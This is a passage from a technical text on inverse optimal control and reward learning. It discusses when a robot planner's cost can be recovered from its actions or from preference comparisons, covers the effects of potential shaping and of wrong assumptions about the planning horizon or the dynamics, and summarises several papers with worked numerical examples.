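The number of unknown weights, two, equals the limit. But a planner with N = 1 cannot affect the next position, which is s + v. Its action is −cv/(1 + c), so recordings of its actions contain no information about a. With N = 2, the first action affects the second position, and actions from two suitably different states determine both weights. If a and c are both 1, the first action is −0.29s − v. Raising a to 2 changes it to −0.44s − 1.22v. The planning horizon therefore affects how much an observer can learn, as well as how well the cart drives.

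To test exactly whether the cost is identifiable, Jin and colleagues treat the unseen actions of every plan as additional unknowns and write down each plan's optimality equations. The cost is identifiable if only one set of parameters solves all the equations. The equations are polynomial, so existing software can list the solutions when there are finitely many.

### When more watching stops helping

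A long recording may contain hardly more information than a short one. Jin and colleagues prove that an observation adds nothing if its state lies in the affine hull of the earlier states, which is the smallest flat region that contains them. For example, the affine hull of two states is the line through them, and that of three states not in line is the plane through them. The new observation adds nothing because an affine function's values at the earlier states determine its value everywhere in their affine hull.

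If the delivery robot drives straight down a corridor at constant speed, its states differ only in how far along it is, so they all lie on one line and two exact observations give as much information as two thousand. Starting the robot off-centre or at an unusual speed can reveal more. For a robot with six state coordinates, seven well-chosen states are enough to learn everything its actions can reveal about the cost, or six if the cost has no linear terms. The proof assumes exact recordings. With noisy ones, repeated observations still help to average out the noise.

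The same argument shows where an ambiguous cost is harmless. All the costs that reproduce the recorded actions also predict the same action everywhere in the affine hull of the recorded states. Outside it,

error in the predicted action ≤ ‖M̂ − M‖ × distance from the hull

where M̂ is the gain under the inferred cost and M the true gain. Since M is unknown, the bound gives the engineer a rate of growth and no actual figure, unless there is some other reason to think that the two gains are close.

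The clearest case in which an engineer can predict a robot's actions but can't recover its objective is when the engineer knows Q and R and only the linear terms are missing. M is then known, and a single exact observation gives b, which is enough to predict the robot's action in every state. But for the robot with six coordinates and two commands, b has only two numbers while the linear terms have eight, and more observations don't narrow the linear terms down any further.

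### Using an inferred cost at another horizon

These guarantees hold for a planner with the same horizon N. An engineer who only needs the old behaviour can copy M and b, so changing N is a good reason to want the cost. Jin and colleagues tested a change of horizon in simulation, using a system with a position, a speed and one input. The original planner looked 10 steps ahead. The observer knew R and had to infer Q from eight state-action pairs recorded in one run. The researchers then used the inferred cost in planners with horizons of 4 and 2 steps, and compared their first actions with those planned under the true cost in 1,000 new states.

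| Mean error in the action | Horizon 4 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4, 5% noise | Horizon 2, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost inferred from replanned actions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Cost inferred as if from one trajectory | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Copied policy | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

The copied policy was bound to do badly because, with exact data, it reproduces the 10-step planner perfectly. Its error of 0.70 is therefore how much the true planner's actions change when the horizon drops from 10 to 4. The inferred cost removes about four fifths of the copied policy's error at both horizons, which is a good result for a cost that was not identifiable. Q has three unknown entries here, and the limit for identifiability is two. With exact data, the true Q would have given zero error, so the remaining 0.16 and 0.38 come from the ambiguity in Q.

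The comparison with the single-trajectory method is harder to interpret. That method treats the eight actions as one eight-step plan, in which the gain should fade towards the end. The recorded gain does not fade, so the method cannot fit even the exact data. Yet when Jin and colleagues added noise to the actions, its error at horizon 4 fell from 0.33 to 0.18, and at horizon 2 it did slightly better than the method it was compared with. They suggest that noise masks the mismatch between the two planning models. It is odd for noise to nearly halve an error, though, and the improvement may be luck, since they ran the simulation once on one small system. The simulation shows that a cost can transfer well without being identifiable, but not that this usually happens.

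### Costs that give the same actions

Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, study a controller that minimises its average cost over an infinite horizon. Like a replanning robot, this controller has one constant gain. They assume that R is known and prove that Q is always identifiable if there are as many inputs as states. If there are fewer inputs, no positive definite Q (one that penalises every departure from the target) is identifiable. This condition is much stricter than requiring the gain to have at least as many entries as Q. With six states and five inputs, Q has 21 independent entries and the gain has 30, but a positive definite Q is still ambiguous. With six states and two inputs, their condition leaves a family of alternatives with ten free parameters.

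One of their examples is the same cart, now charged for its current position. If the cost is s² + u², the best long-run action is about −0.48s − 1.25v. The following cost leads to exactly the same action in every state:

s² + 2αsv + αv² + u²

Any α between 0 and 1 works, including 0.5. The extra terms equal α times the square of the next position minus α times the square of the current one, so this is potential shaping. The shaping goes unnoticed because the new cost is still an ordinary quadratic with the same R. The extra terms depend only on the current state, since the cart's input cannot change the next position, only the one after that.

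Assuming that Q is diagonal forces α to be zero and leaves a single answer. But if the true α is 0.5, the diagonal cost is wrong even though it fits the recording perfectly.

The mistake matters only once someone shortens the planning horizon. With the cart at rest at s = 3, an infinite-horizon controller applies −1.44 under both costs. A two-step planner without a terminal cost applies 0 under s² + u², because no action can improve the two positions that count toward its cost. With α = 0.5, it applies −1. Someone observing the infinite-horizon controller could not have known which of these two actions the two-step planner would take.

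Prediction requires only the gain, not Q. Zhang and Ringh construct a convex optimisation problem, in which any local solution is also global, and prove that the gain of its solution converges to the true one as the number of recorded trajectories grows, even with noise in both the motion and the measurements. They tested it on a simulated rehabilitation exercise in which a patient turns a crank to move a pointer on a screen. The error in the gain roughly halved when the number of trajectories quadrupled. Q remained ambiguous because the crank has two states and only one input.

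Their results are for an infinite horizon, but they expect similar results for long finite horizons. Early in a long plan, the gain hardly depends on how the plan ends, and several versions of Q give nearly the same gain. A robot that replans over a long horizon uses only these early gains, so its recordings lack the information in the late gains that the uniqueness proof for a single plan relies on.

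### Stage cost or terminal cost

The proof for a single plan also assumed no terminal cost. Many planners have one, and an observer who has to infer it faces a further ambiguity. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) describes this ambiguity for the continuous-time linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a controller with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost.

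For the cart the idea needs only one fact. The square of its final position equals the square of its starting position plus the total of 2sv accumulated along the way. An engineer can therefore add a charge of s² at the end and a rebate of 2sv per second during the run, and every trajectory from a given start changes in cost by the same amount. The best trajectory remains the best. In general, for any symmetric matrix S with SB = 0 and any number τ,

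new Q = Q + τ(AᵀS + SA)

new terminal weight = terminal weight − τS

leaves the behaviour unchanged. A nonzero S of this kind exists whenever there are fewer inputs than states. If Q is positive definite and S is positive semidefinite (xᵀSx is never negative), small negative values of τ also keep both weights valid as costs. The proof concerns complete trajectories, but it carries over to replanning, because a change that leaves the whole plan as it was also leaves its first action as it was.

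This trade is less dangerous than the ambiguity in the cart's long-run cost, as long as the engineer keeps the stage cost and the terminal cost together. The two changes cancel over a plan of any length, so the pair gives the same behaviour as the original costs at every planning horizon. Problems arise when someone keeps the inferred stage cost but replaces the terminal cost with a hand-written one, because the new terminal cost lacks the increase that offset the reduction in the stage cost.

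Yu and colleagues show that uniqueness can be restored by assuming that the terminal weight is a known multiple of Q and fixing the overall scale. They define an index that measures how visibly any permitted change in the cost would violate the optimality conditions. A positive index is sufficient for the data to determine the cost, and it is also necessary if Q is positive definite. When the index is positive but close to zero, the cost is unique in theory, but small measurement errors can greatly change the estimate.

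### Unknown horizons and unknown dynamics

An observer who does not know the horizon N can confuse a short horizon with a low cost weight. Let x be a robot's distance from the centre of a corridor and u its move, so that the next distance is x + u. A two-step planner with cost x² + u² per step halves the distance each time, and so does an infinite-horizon controller with cost x²/2 + u². Their trajectories are identical, so an observer who assumes the wrong horizon infers a weight on distance that is wrong by a factor of two. *Stability margins of nonlinear receding horizon control via inverse optimality* (Magni and Sepulchre, 1997) proves for several replanning schemes, including nonlinear ones, that the resulting controller is itself optimal for some cost, so behaviour that looks optimal is not evidence that the observer has assumed the right horizon.

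*Statistically Consistent Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Tracking with Random Time Horizon* (2022) treats the length of the task as random and proves, under its assumptions, that the true cost is the unique solution of a convex problem, so a varying horizon does not by itself prevent recovery of the cost. However, the agent there follows an optimal plan whose gains change as the end approaches, and replanning removes the information in those changes.

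Unknown dynamics make the objective harder to identify. If the robot's distance from the centre halves at every step, the robot may be steering, or the floor may slope towards the middle. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) shows that for an infinite-horizon controller, observations of the state determine only the combined effect of the dynamics and the control. The dynamics matrices A and B and the cost matrices Q and R cannot be separated without further knowledge. Recording some of the inputs helps, as does observing a finite plan carried out to its end.

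A finite plan helps because its gain varies over time. Yu and colleagues prove that if the gain is constant, even exact records of states and inputs cannot separate the dynamics matrices A and B. A linear planner that replans over a fixed horizon N has a constant gain, so the engineer has to learn the dynamics some other way, for instance by sending the robot test commands.

Real robots' actions are also limited. Once the delivery robot reaches its top speed, its action is no longer the same affine function of the state, so the count and the affine-hull results no longer apply. The action then shows only that the robot would have gone at least that fast without the limit. Jin and colleagues leave nonlinear dynamics and other forms of cost to future work.

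### Watching a planner and asking a rater

An exact action gives much more information than a rater's answer about two clips. It comes from the best plan available in that state and supplies m equations, while a comparison supplies one yes-or-no answer. It also shows how the planner values the states where its plans end, which comparisons of completed trajectories do not determine. In the example of the two routes, observing a one-step planner once would be enough to distinguish the original cost from the shaped one, but raters who saw full routes could not distinguish them.

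The cart gives the opposite case. Recordings of the long-horizon controller cannot distinguish s² + u² from the version with α = 0.5, but a rater's comparisons of two two-step clips can. Both clips start at rest at s = 3. The cart is left untouched in the first and gets a push of −1 at the start of the second. The untouched and pushed clips have total costs of 18 and 19 under s² + u², and 18 and 16.5 under the alternative. A summed-cost rater who follows the logistic formula therefore prefers the untouched clip 73% of the time under s² + u² and 18% under the alternative. The rater must judge by summed cost, because shaping does not change a regret rater's answers, so those answers could not distinguish the two costs either.

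Comparisons with logistic noise can also reveal the scale of the cost, which actions never do. Raters can also rank bad trajectories, which a good planner never produces. Its actions therefore don't show whether scraping a wall has a higher cost than stopping abruptly in front of someone. In the linear-quadratic theory, the assumed shape of the cost fills this gap, so a few weights fitted to good behaviour also determine the cost of bad behaviour. A neural network has no such fixed shape, so if it is trained only on smooth driving, its costs for collisions could be almost anything.

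Finally, the actions of an existing controller reveal the cost that its engineer wrote, which may not be what the people in the corridor want. If the recorded actions come from someone whose preferences matter, they can determine part of the cost, and comparisons can determine the rest. For the cart, with R known, the actions determine everything except α, so comparisons of two-step clips would only need to determine α.

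## What theory says when the assumed horizon or model is wrong

Most of the proofs so far assume that the engineer knows the right planning horizon and dynamics. In practice both are guesses. A person who steers the delivery robot by remote control can't report how many steps ahead they plan, and the robot's model of its own wheels is always slightly off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that when the cost function is learned from observed behaviour, a slightly wrong guess does not guarantee an only slightly wrong cost function.

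### Small errors in the discount or the dynamics

Their theory uses a discount factor γ in place of a fixed horizon. A planner with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 to about 100.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses behaviour from the true cost by a rule g, and the engineer assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the engineer infers a cost function that would produce the observed behaviour under f. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if every cost function the engineer could infer is within ε of the true one. They also require that every behaviour possible under g is possible under f, and that the inferred cost would be within ε of the true one if the demonstrator did follow f.

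The distance between two cost functions is calculated by first removing the parts that don't affect how a cost ranks policies, such as potential shaping, and rescaling what remains to length one. The distance is then half the straight-line distance between the two rescaled costs. A distance of 0 means the two costs rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the angle between the rescaled costs is 60 degrees.

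Now let f and g differ only in the discount factor. If potential shaping leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, as it does for optimal behaviour and the usual noisy versions of it, then f is not ε-robust to g for any ε below 0.5. This holds however close the two discount factors are, as long as actions can affect the next state.

Shaping with a discount factor γ adds γφ(next state) − φ(x) to the stage cost. The φ terms cancel along a trajectory only at that γ. At any other discount factor, the remainder can outweigh the rest of the cost, because φ can be arbitrarily large. Two cost functions can therefore lead to identical behaviour at one discount factor and rank policies in opposite orders at another. The distance between them is then 1, so any estimate is at least 0.5 from one of them.

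Skalse and Abate show how this happens with a three-state example. In one version, a delivery robot can take a direct corridor in one step or go through the lobby in two, and the second step is discounted.

| | Cost function 1 | Cost function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct corridor | 10 | 10 |
| Lobby, first step | 4 | −176 |
| Lobby, second step | 5 | 205 |
| Lobby in total, discount factor 0.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
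| Lobby in total, discount factor 0.91 | 8.55 | 10.55 |

A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves the same way under both cost functions, but at 0.91 the demonstrator prefers the direct corridor under the second.

The example also requires extreme costs, since the second cost function needs charges of about 200 to reverse a choice between routes that differ by 1.5. If the engineer limits the magnitude of every charge to 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the total for the lobby by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the allowed costs might avoid their negative results, although the true cost must also satisfy the restriction. Limiting each charge helps less with long tasks. For example, a charge of 1 per step forever totals 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 50 at 0.98.

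A second theorem covers the dynamics, with the same threshold of 0.5. Suppose the demonstrator drove the robot on a slippery floor, where a command to go east takes it straight east, north-east or south-east with equal probability. One cost function assigns −1 to each of these outcomes. Another assigns +1 to straight east and −2 to each diagonal. Both average −1, so if moves west have the opposite costs, the demonstrator behaves identically under both. On a dry floor, where the robot always goes straight, it goes east under the first cost function and west under the second. This example requires a cost that depends on where the robot ends up, which a stage cost ℓ(x, u) does not. Shaping can still cause problems with a stage cost, because the value of φ at the next state depends on the dynamics.

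If the demonstrator's choices have logistic noise, a wrong guess about the amount of noise is harmless, because it only changes the scale of the inferred cost. But small deviations from the assumed choice rule can be serious. Skalse and Abate prove that no rule in which behaviour changes continuously with the cost is robust to all such deviations. Their proof uses a demonstrator with very weak preferences. Multiplying a cost by a tiny positive or a tiny negative number gives nearly the same noisy behaviour, although the preferences are opposite. Requiring the cost to have a minimum size doesn't help, because a large shaping term can meet that minimum even when the preferences are weak. With logistic noise, the engineer can recognise this case because the actions look almost random.

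All these theorems concern the worst case. If the true cost is probably simple and the learning method is biased toward simple costs, robustness among simple costs would be enough to make a large error unlikely. Skalse and Abate leave a fuller analysis of probable errors to future work.

Comparisons of clips avoid part of the problem when raters judge clips by their summed cost, because the engineer can fit those answers without a model of the dynamics. To fit the regret model, the engineer still has to guess the dynamics and discount factor that the rater has in mind.

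### Assuming too short a horizon on purpose

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. When demonstrations are scarce, an engineer can often get better behaviour by assuming a horizon shorter than the true one. They fit a reward under an assumed discount factor γ̂, let a planner use both, and evaluate the resulting policy under the true reward and the true discount factor γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

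loss ≤ 2r/(1 − γ̂)² × √(log(SP/2δ) / 2n) + r(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Here r is the maximum reward per step, S is the number of states, n is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at the assumed discount factor. The first term is the error from fitting a reward to limited data, which decreases with n and increases with γ̂. The second term is the loss from planning with too short a horizon, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The best γ̂ may therefore be below γ₀.

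The bound can explain why a shorter horizon might do better, but not by how much. The second term equals r times the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1 − γ₀) and 1/(1 − γ̂). If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the engineer assumes 0.9, the term is 100 − 10 = 90 times the maximum reward. No policy can lose more than 100 times the maximum reward, so this term alone allows a loss close to the worst possible. With 100 states, 100 demonstrated pairs and 95% confidence, the first term adds at least 37, even if P is only 1. At the true discount factor, the second term disappears, but the first is at least 3,717. The bound therefore favours the shorter horizon in this case, but both totals are larger than any possible loss.

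Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four kinds of simulated task with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two were grids with rewards at a few goals, one with 100 states and 4 goals and the other with 225 states and 6 goals. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. They generated 10 environments of each kind and used two standard learning methods, based on linear programming and maximum entropy. In each environment, they fitted a reward to 80% of the demonstrated pairs for each of 20 discount factors between 0 and 0.99, then chose the discount factor that best predicted the expert's actions in the other 20%.

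The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, with both methods and every amount of data. When data were limited, the number of states with a wrong action generally fell as the discount factor rose, reached a minimum, and then climbed sharply. The discount factors chosen on the held-out data did almost as well as those chosen by an oracle that could check every state. They also led to clearly fewer wrong actions than 0.99, which is more important than their being lower, since the search covered only values below 0.99. However, the number of wrong actions doesn't measure the loss in the bound, because several mistakes in corners that the robot never visits may increase that loss less than one mistake at a busy junction.

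In the experiments, the best discount factor started high, fell sharply as the amount of data grew, and then gradually rose again. The bound does not predict this fall, because more data shrink only its first term, so the discount factor that minimises it can only stay the same or rise. Xu and colleagues explain that with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps the method work out what to do in states that the expert never visited, a benefit the bound does not include.

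Xu and colleagues prove that the number of policies, P, grows with the discount factor, from 1 when γ̂ is 0 to a very large number as γ̂ approaches 1. But P starts at 1 only if every candidate reward favours the same immediate action in each state. If the reward can be any function of state and action, a planner with no foresight can already produce every policy, because the engineer can give the desired action in each state a reward of 1 and the others 0. P then cannot grow. The linear-programming results are consistent with this flexibility, because with plenty of data the method matched the expert well even at small discount factors, where the second term of the bound is close to its maximum. The evidence for short horizons therefore comes more from the experiments than from the proof.

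In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) study planners that know the reward but have only an approximate model, and object that earlier bounds of this kind ignore the structure of the environment. Their bound on the loss from a short horizon can be tighter because it depends on how much the cost-to-go differs between states and how strongly actions influence the next state. In a deterministic environment, planning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 loses at most 9 times the largest difference in cost-to-go between two states, provided that raising the discount factor above 0.99 would not change the best policy. That difference can be at most 10 times the maximum reward, which again gives a limit of 90 times the maximum reward. If the difference is no more than the maximum reward, the limit is 9 times the maximum reward. If both discount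 factors lead to the same policy, the limit is zero.

### Good behaviour from a wrong cost

Skalse and Abate's results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues because the two papers address different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred cost ranks policies as the true cost does, while Xu and colleagues ask how well a planner behaves when it uses the inferred cost with the discount factor that the engineer assumed while fitting it. An error in the discount factor can distort the inferred cost, but the effect of that distortion can largely cancel out when the planner uses the same wrong discount factor. For example, an observer who mistakes the two-step corridor planner for one with an infinite horizon infers only half the true weight on distance, but still predicts every move correctly.

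The error shows when someone interprets or reuses the learned cost without the assumption behind it. The engineer might conclude from the halved weight that people care little about keeping to the centre, or add a penalty for battery use, which would then count for twice as much relative to distance as it should. Using the cost in a planner with a different horizon would also expose the error. Skalse and Abate similarly find that, under the standard behavioural models, ambiguity in the reward is harmless as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. They prove that this guarantee does not hold under other dynamics or another discount factor.

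### Inferring the horizon along with the cost

Xu and colleagues describe their method as learning the reward and the horizon together, but it selects the horizon that best predicts held-out actions. This horizon was shorter than the expert's true horizon throughout their experiments, so it should not be read as an estimate of how far ahead the expert looked.

An engineer who wants to learn the true horizon needs more varied data. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, consider several experts who share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, doctors taking patients off a ventilator might agree on what counts as recovery, while some give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. Yao and colleagues show that, for experts with a standard kind of noisy behaviour, if the assumed discount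 factors are wrong, either no reward fits all the experts or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. With more than two experts, they found that only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the data could often identify both the reward and the discount factors.

More experts help because each one alone leaves a shaping function undetermined. A single reward has to explain all of them, each at a different discount factor, so wrong discount factors would have to meet more conditions by coincidence with each added expert. When Yao and colleagues extended the linear-programming approach directly to several experts, it sometimes gave different experts the same discount factor, so they had to require the experts' policies to be distinguishable under the learned reward. That requirement assumes that the experts' different discount factors lead to different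 behaviour.

The same idea works for a robot whose horizon the engineer can change. With a cost of x² + u² per step and no terminal cost, the corridor planner removes 50% of its distance from the centre in each move if its horizon is two steps, and 60% if its horizon is three. Suppose the weight on effort is known to be 1. A recording of the two-step planner alone fits a two-step horizon with a weight of 1 on distance, a three-step horizon with a weight of about 0.62, or an infinite horizon with a weight of 0.5. Adding a recording of the three-step planner rules out the alternatives, because with a weight of 0.62 even an infinite horizon removes only about 54%, and with a weight of 0.5 no horizon removes more than 50%. Two and three steps are therefore the only horizons that fit both recordings, and the weight on distance has to be 1. But this requires the stage cost to stay the same when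 the horizon changes, which it doesn't if the engineer retunes the weights for each horizon.

### Costs for a planner with limits

A wrong cost can also be exactly what the engineer wants, as in the lane-change example of Jain and colleagues. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the designer's reward, which measures success, from the reward that the agent pursues. In terms of costs, the designer looks for

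the cost that minimises J(behaviour of the planner when it uses that cost)

where J is the designer's own total cost. For a planner with an unlimited horizon and a perfect model, the designer's own cost is already a best choice. A planner with limits may do better with another one, because a suitable cost can make up for what the planner overlooks. It need not do worse, as long as the search includes the designer's own cost and estimates J accurately. Sorg and colleagues demonstrated in experiments that such rewards can reduce the harm from several common limits on agents.

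A substitute has to suit its environment. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that choose each action by a one-step score, with language-model agents in mind. For any fixed score that prefers one action to another, there is an environment where following the score earns nothing while the best policy earns an arbitrarily large reward. In a fixed environment, the advantage is always a good score, but computing it requires accounting for later consequences.

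In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) turn the search into a reinforcement learning algorithm. An inner loop trains a policy on an adjustable reward and discount factor. An outer loop scores that policy by the designer's reward, subtracts a penalty that grows with the discount factor, and adjusts the inner loop's reward and discount factor. The penalty favours rewards that lead to good behaviour even when the learner looks only a short way ahead. Gupta and colleagues also prove that potential shaping can make a standard policy-gradient learner's updates noisier but doesn't change their average, because the learner adds up rewards to the end of each episode. For a planner that stops early, as in the two-route example, shaping can determine whether it picks the right route.

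### Correcting the cost for a wrong model

The same approach can compensate for errors in the planner's model. Gros and Zanon (2020), in *Data-Driven Economic NMPC Using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a planner with a wrong model can still act optimally if it has the right stage and terminal costs. Let V be the true cost-to-go, computed with the real dynamics. Without discounting, the adjusted costs are

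adjusted stage cost = ℓ(x, u) + V(actual next state) − V(predicted next state)

adjusted terminal cost = V(last predicted state)

If the actual next state is random, its V is an average over the possible outcomes. The adjustment corrects the planner's cost for whatever its prediction leaves out.

Suppose the delivery robot can take the main corridor, with a stage cost of 2, or a side passage, with a stage cost of 3. The main corridor leads to a queue at the lift, where the cost-to-go is 12, but the model predicts a clear corridor with a cost-to-go of 4. The model correctly predicts a cost-to-go of 6 for the side passage.

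| | Main corridor | Side passage |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 2 + 12 = 14 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Total with the wrong model and the original stage cost | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Adjusted stage cost | 2 + 12 − 4 = 10 | 3 + 6 − 6 = 3 |
| Total with the wrong model and the adjusted cost | 10 + 4 = 14 | 3 + 6 = 9 |

The robot joins the queue with the original stage cost, even though its terminal cost is exact, but takes the side passage with the adjusted cost.

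In longer plans, the V terms of the intermediate predicted states cancel, as they do in potential shaping. The total cost of a plan is then V(x_0) plus the advantages of the planned actions, each taken in the state the model predicts. The lowest-cost plan therefore consists entirely of actions with zero advantage, and its first action is optimal for the real robot. Predictions for later steps may be badly wrong, but the planner discards the actions planned for those steps. The argument holds for any horizon, even a single step, as long as V is finite in every state the model predicts.

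The theorem shows that a sufficiently flexible pair of costs can make up for a poor model. It does not make the problem easier, since an engineer who knew V and the real dynamics could simply choose the best action. Gros and Zanon use reinforcement learning to search for such a pair of costs, based on the costs that the real system incurs. If the family of costs is limited or there is too little data, the result is only an approximation and the guarantee no longer applies.

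### Moving the cost to another planner

A cost function designed for one planner can fail in another because the second planner may count the same consequence twice. Suppose entering the main corridor costs 1 and leads to a delay that costs 4, but the delay falls beyond the planner's horizon. A substitute cost function chosen for this planner adds 4 at the entrance, so the planner correctly computes the corridor's total cost as 5. A planner with a longer horizon includes both the delay and the added 4, and computes a total of 9. If the side passage costs 7, this planner takes it and incurs a cost 2 higher than necessary. A planner with a shorter horizon may underestimate costs, because the substitute doesn't account for consequences that were already within the original planner's horizon.

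Improving the model can do similar harm. If the engineer corrects the lift prediction but keeps the adjusted stage cost, the planner computes a cost of 10 + 12 = 22 for the main corridor instead of 14. If the side passage cost 15, the robot would take it by mistake.

| Cost given to the planner | After a change of horizon | After a change of the planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| True stage cost with the exact cost-to-go as terminal cost | Optimal if the model is right | Optimal if the new model is right |
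| Adjusted pair of Gros and Zanon | Optimal | Can go wrong, even if the new model is better |
| Exact advantage without a terminal cost | Optimal | Optimal |
| Substitute tuned for one planner's closed loop | Can go wrong | Can go wrong |

The exact advantage still works under both changes because every state, real or predicted, has an action with zero cost. But it depends on the real dynamics and the task, so the engineer has to recompute it when the building repairs its lift or the robot gets a new delivery address. The true stage cost stays the same as long as people's preferences do. It is also the only one of these costs that shows how much people mind a second of delay or a robot passing close by.

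## Simulations that learn planner costs from computer-generated judgments

Researchers can use a simulation to measure how well a planner works after a few hundred comparisons, which proofs about unlimited data don't establish. They can do this because they choose the true cost, use it to generate the answers, and then score the trained planner against it. Krupa and colleagues ran two such studies. Their paper's title refers to human preferences, but a formula generated every label, without error.

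### Three masses on springs

Springs connect three objects, and the planner pushes the two outer ones with limited force to bring all three to rest at a target. The state is the objects' positions and velocities. In the first study, the true stage cost puts a weight of 40 on each squared position, 5 on each squared velocity and 0.2 on each squared force. The labelling formula adds up this cost over each 10-step clip and marks the clip with the lower total as preferred.

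Krupa and colleagues generated 50 trajectories from random starting states, using controllers with random weights, and paired them at random. They then used the logistic model to fit a general quadratic cost with 24 weights, 21 for the state and three for the forces. Each fit took less than two seconds on a laptop. For each number of pairs, they fitted the cost from 20 random initial guesses and kept the one that best predicted 500 test pairs. They gave this cost to a planner with a 10-step horizon and no terminal cost, and measured the true cost of 200 new runs of 30 steps each.

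| Cost given to the planner | Test pairs predicted correctly | Average true cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | – | 1.000 |
| Random weights | 82.6% | 1.833 |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 92.0% | 1.355 |
| Learned from 60 pairs | 94.8% | 1.108 |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 95.0% | 1.230 |
| Learned from 400 pairs | 99.4% | 1.043 |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 99.8% | 1.013 |

With 1,000 training pairs, the runs had a cost only 1.3% higher than runs planned with the true weights. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, since random weights already predict 82.6% of the answers. This is probably because random pairs usually start in different states, and a clip that starts close to the target tends to have a lower cost under almost any weights. Also, 50 trajectories form only 1,225 distinct pairs. If the test pairs came from the same 50 trajectories, more than half of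 them would also be among the 1,000 training pairs.

The first study is also a weak test of consequences that come after the clip ends. In the second study, which used the same masses, half of the training trajectories were close to the target after six steps. If the first study was similar, a 10-step clip showed most of what mattered in a 30-step run.

### Good control with the wrong weights

The true weight matrices are diagonal, so they put no weight on products such as one object's position times another's. The learned matrices typically put large weights on such products. One possible reason is that there are too few answers. An error-free answer shows only that one trajectory's total cost is lower than another's, and 20 such answers leave a wide range of possible values for 24 weights. This ambiguity shrinks as answers accumulate. The other possible reason is structural ambiguity, which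 remains even with unlimited answers.

For these masses, even unlimited comparisons would leave the overall scale of the cost undetermined, but nothing else. If two quadratic costs rank all trajectories in the same order, ties included, then one total must be an increasing function of the other. Since the dynamics are linear, halving every position, velocity and force gives another possible trajectory and divides both totals by four. The same reasoning works for other factors, so one total must be a constant multiple of the other. Different weights also can't give the same total on every trajectory, as long as the two forces can steer all three objects. The errors in the learned cost therefore come from limited data, and more varied trajectories would in principle remove them. To limit the range of possible scales, Krupa and colleagues required the first position weight to be at least 1.

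Far more costs are consistent with the planner's actions than with the comparisons. As in the earlier count for six state coordinates and two inputs, the actions depend on only 12 numbers while the forces stay within their limits, but the cost has 23 unknowns. A cost can therefore describe the rater badly and still control the masses well. The low true cost of the runs is good evidence about behaviour at a 10-step horizon, but an engineer can't rely on it to interpret the weights or change the horizon.

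### A preference that the cost cannot express

In the second study, the formula selects the trajectory that settles sooner. A trajectory settles when the objects' combined distance from the target falls to 0.1 and stays there. If both settle at the same step, the formula selects the one with the smaller peak force. Clips and plans are 15 steps long, and the forces have no limit.

A quadratic cost can't reproduce this preference exactly. For example, one trajectory might swing out to a distance of 0.5 and settle at step 5, while another hovers at 0.11 and settles at step 6. The formula ranks the first higher, but a cost based on squared distance will usually rank the second higher. With 400 or 1,000 pairs, the fitted cost ranked only about 95% of its training pairs correctly, even though the labels contained no errors.

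| Cost given to the planner | Test pairs predicted correctly | Median steps to settle | Longest | Median when labels ignore force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 10 |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 90.6% | 16 | over 30 | 10 |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| Learned from 400 pairs | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 5 |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 5 |

The cost learned from 20 pairs predicts the formula's answers clearly better than random weights do, but its planner takes 16 steps to settle instead of 10. This is one fitted cost, so chance may have contributed. However, accuracy also predicted planner performance poorly in the first study. The costs learned from 60 and 100 pairs differed in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points (one test pair), but their runs cost 11% and 23% more, respectively, than runs with the true weights.

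The last column of the table gives the results when Krupa and colleagues dropped the rule about force from the labels. With 1,000 pairs, the planner's median settling time fell from 8 steps to 5, and its average peak force rose from 2.4 to 6.4. The original formula would probably rank this planner higher from most starting states, because it uses force only to break ties in settling time. A quadratic cost has to trade force against distance at a fixed rate and can't use force only as a tie-breaker, so the labels that depended on force made the planner too gentle by the formula's standard. Even with 1,000 pairs, the planner trained on those labels settled more slowly than the median training trajectory, which took 6 steps.

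### Why prediction and control come apart

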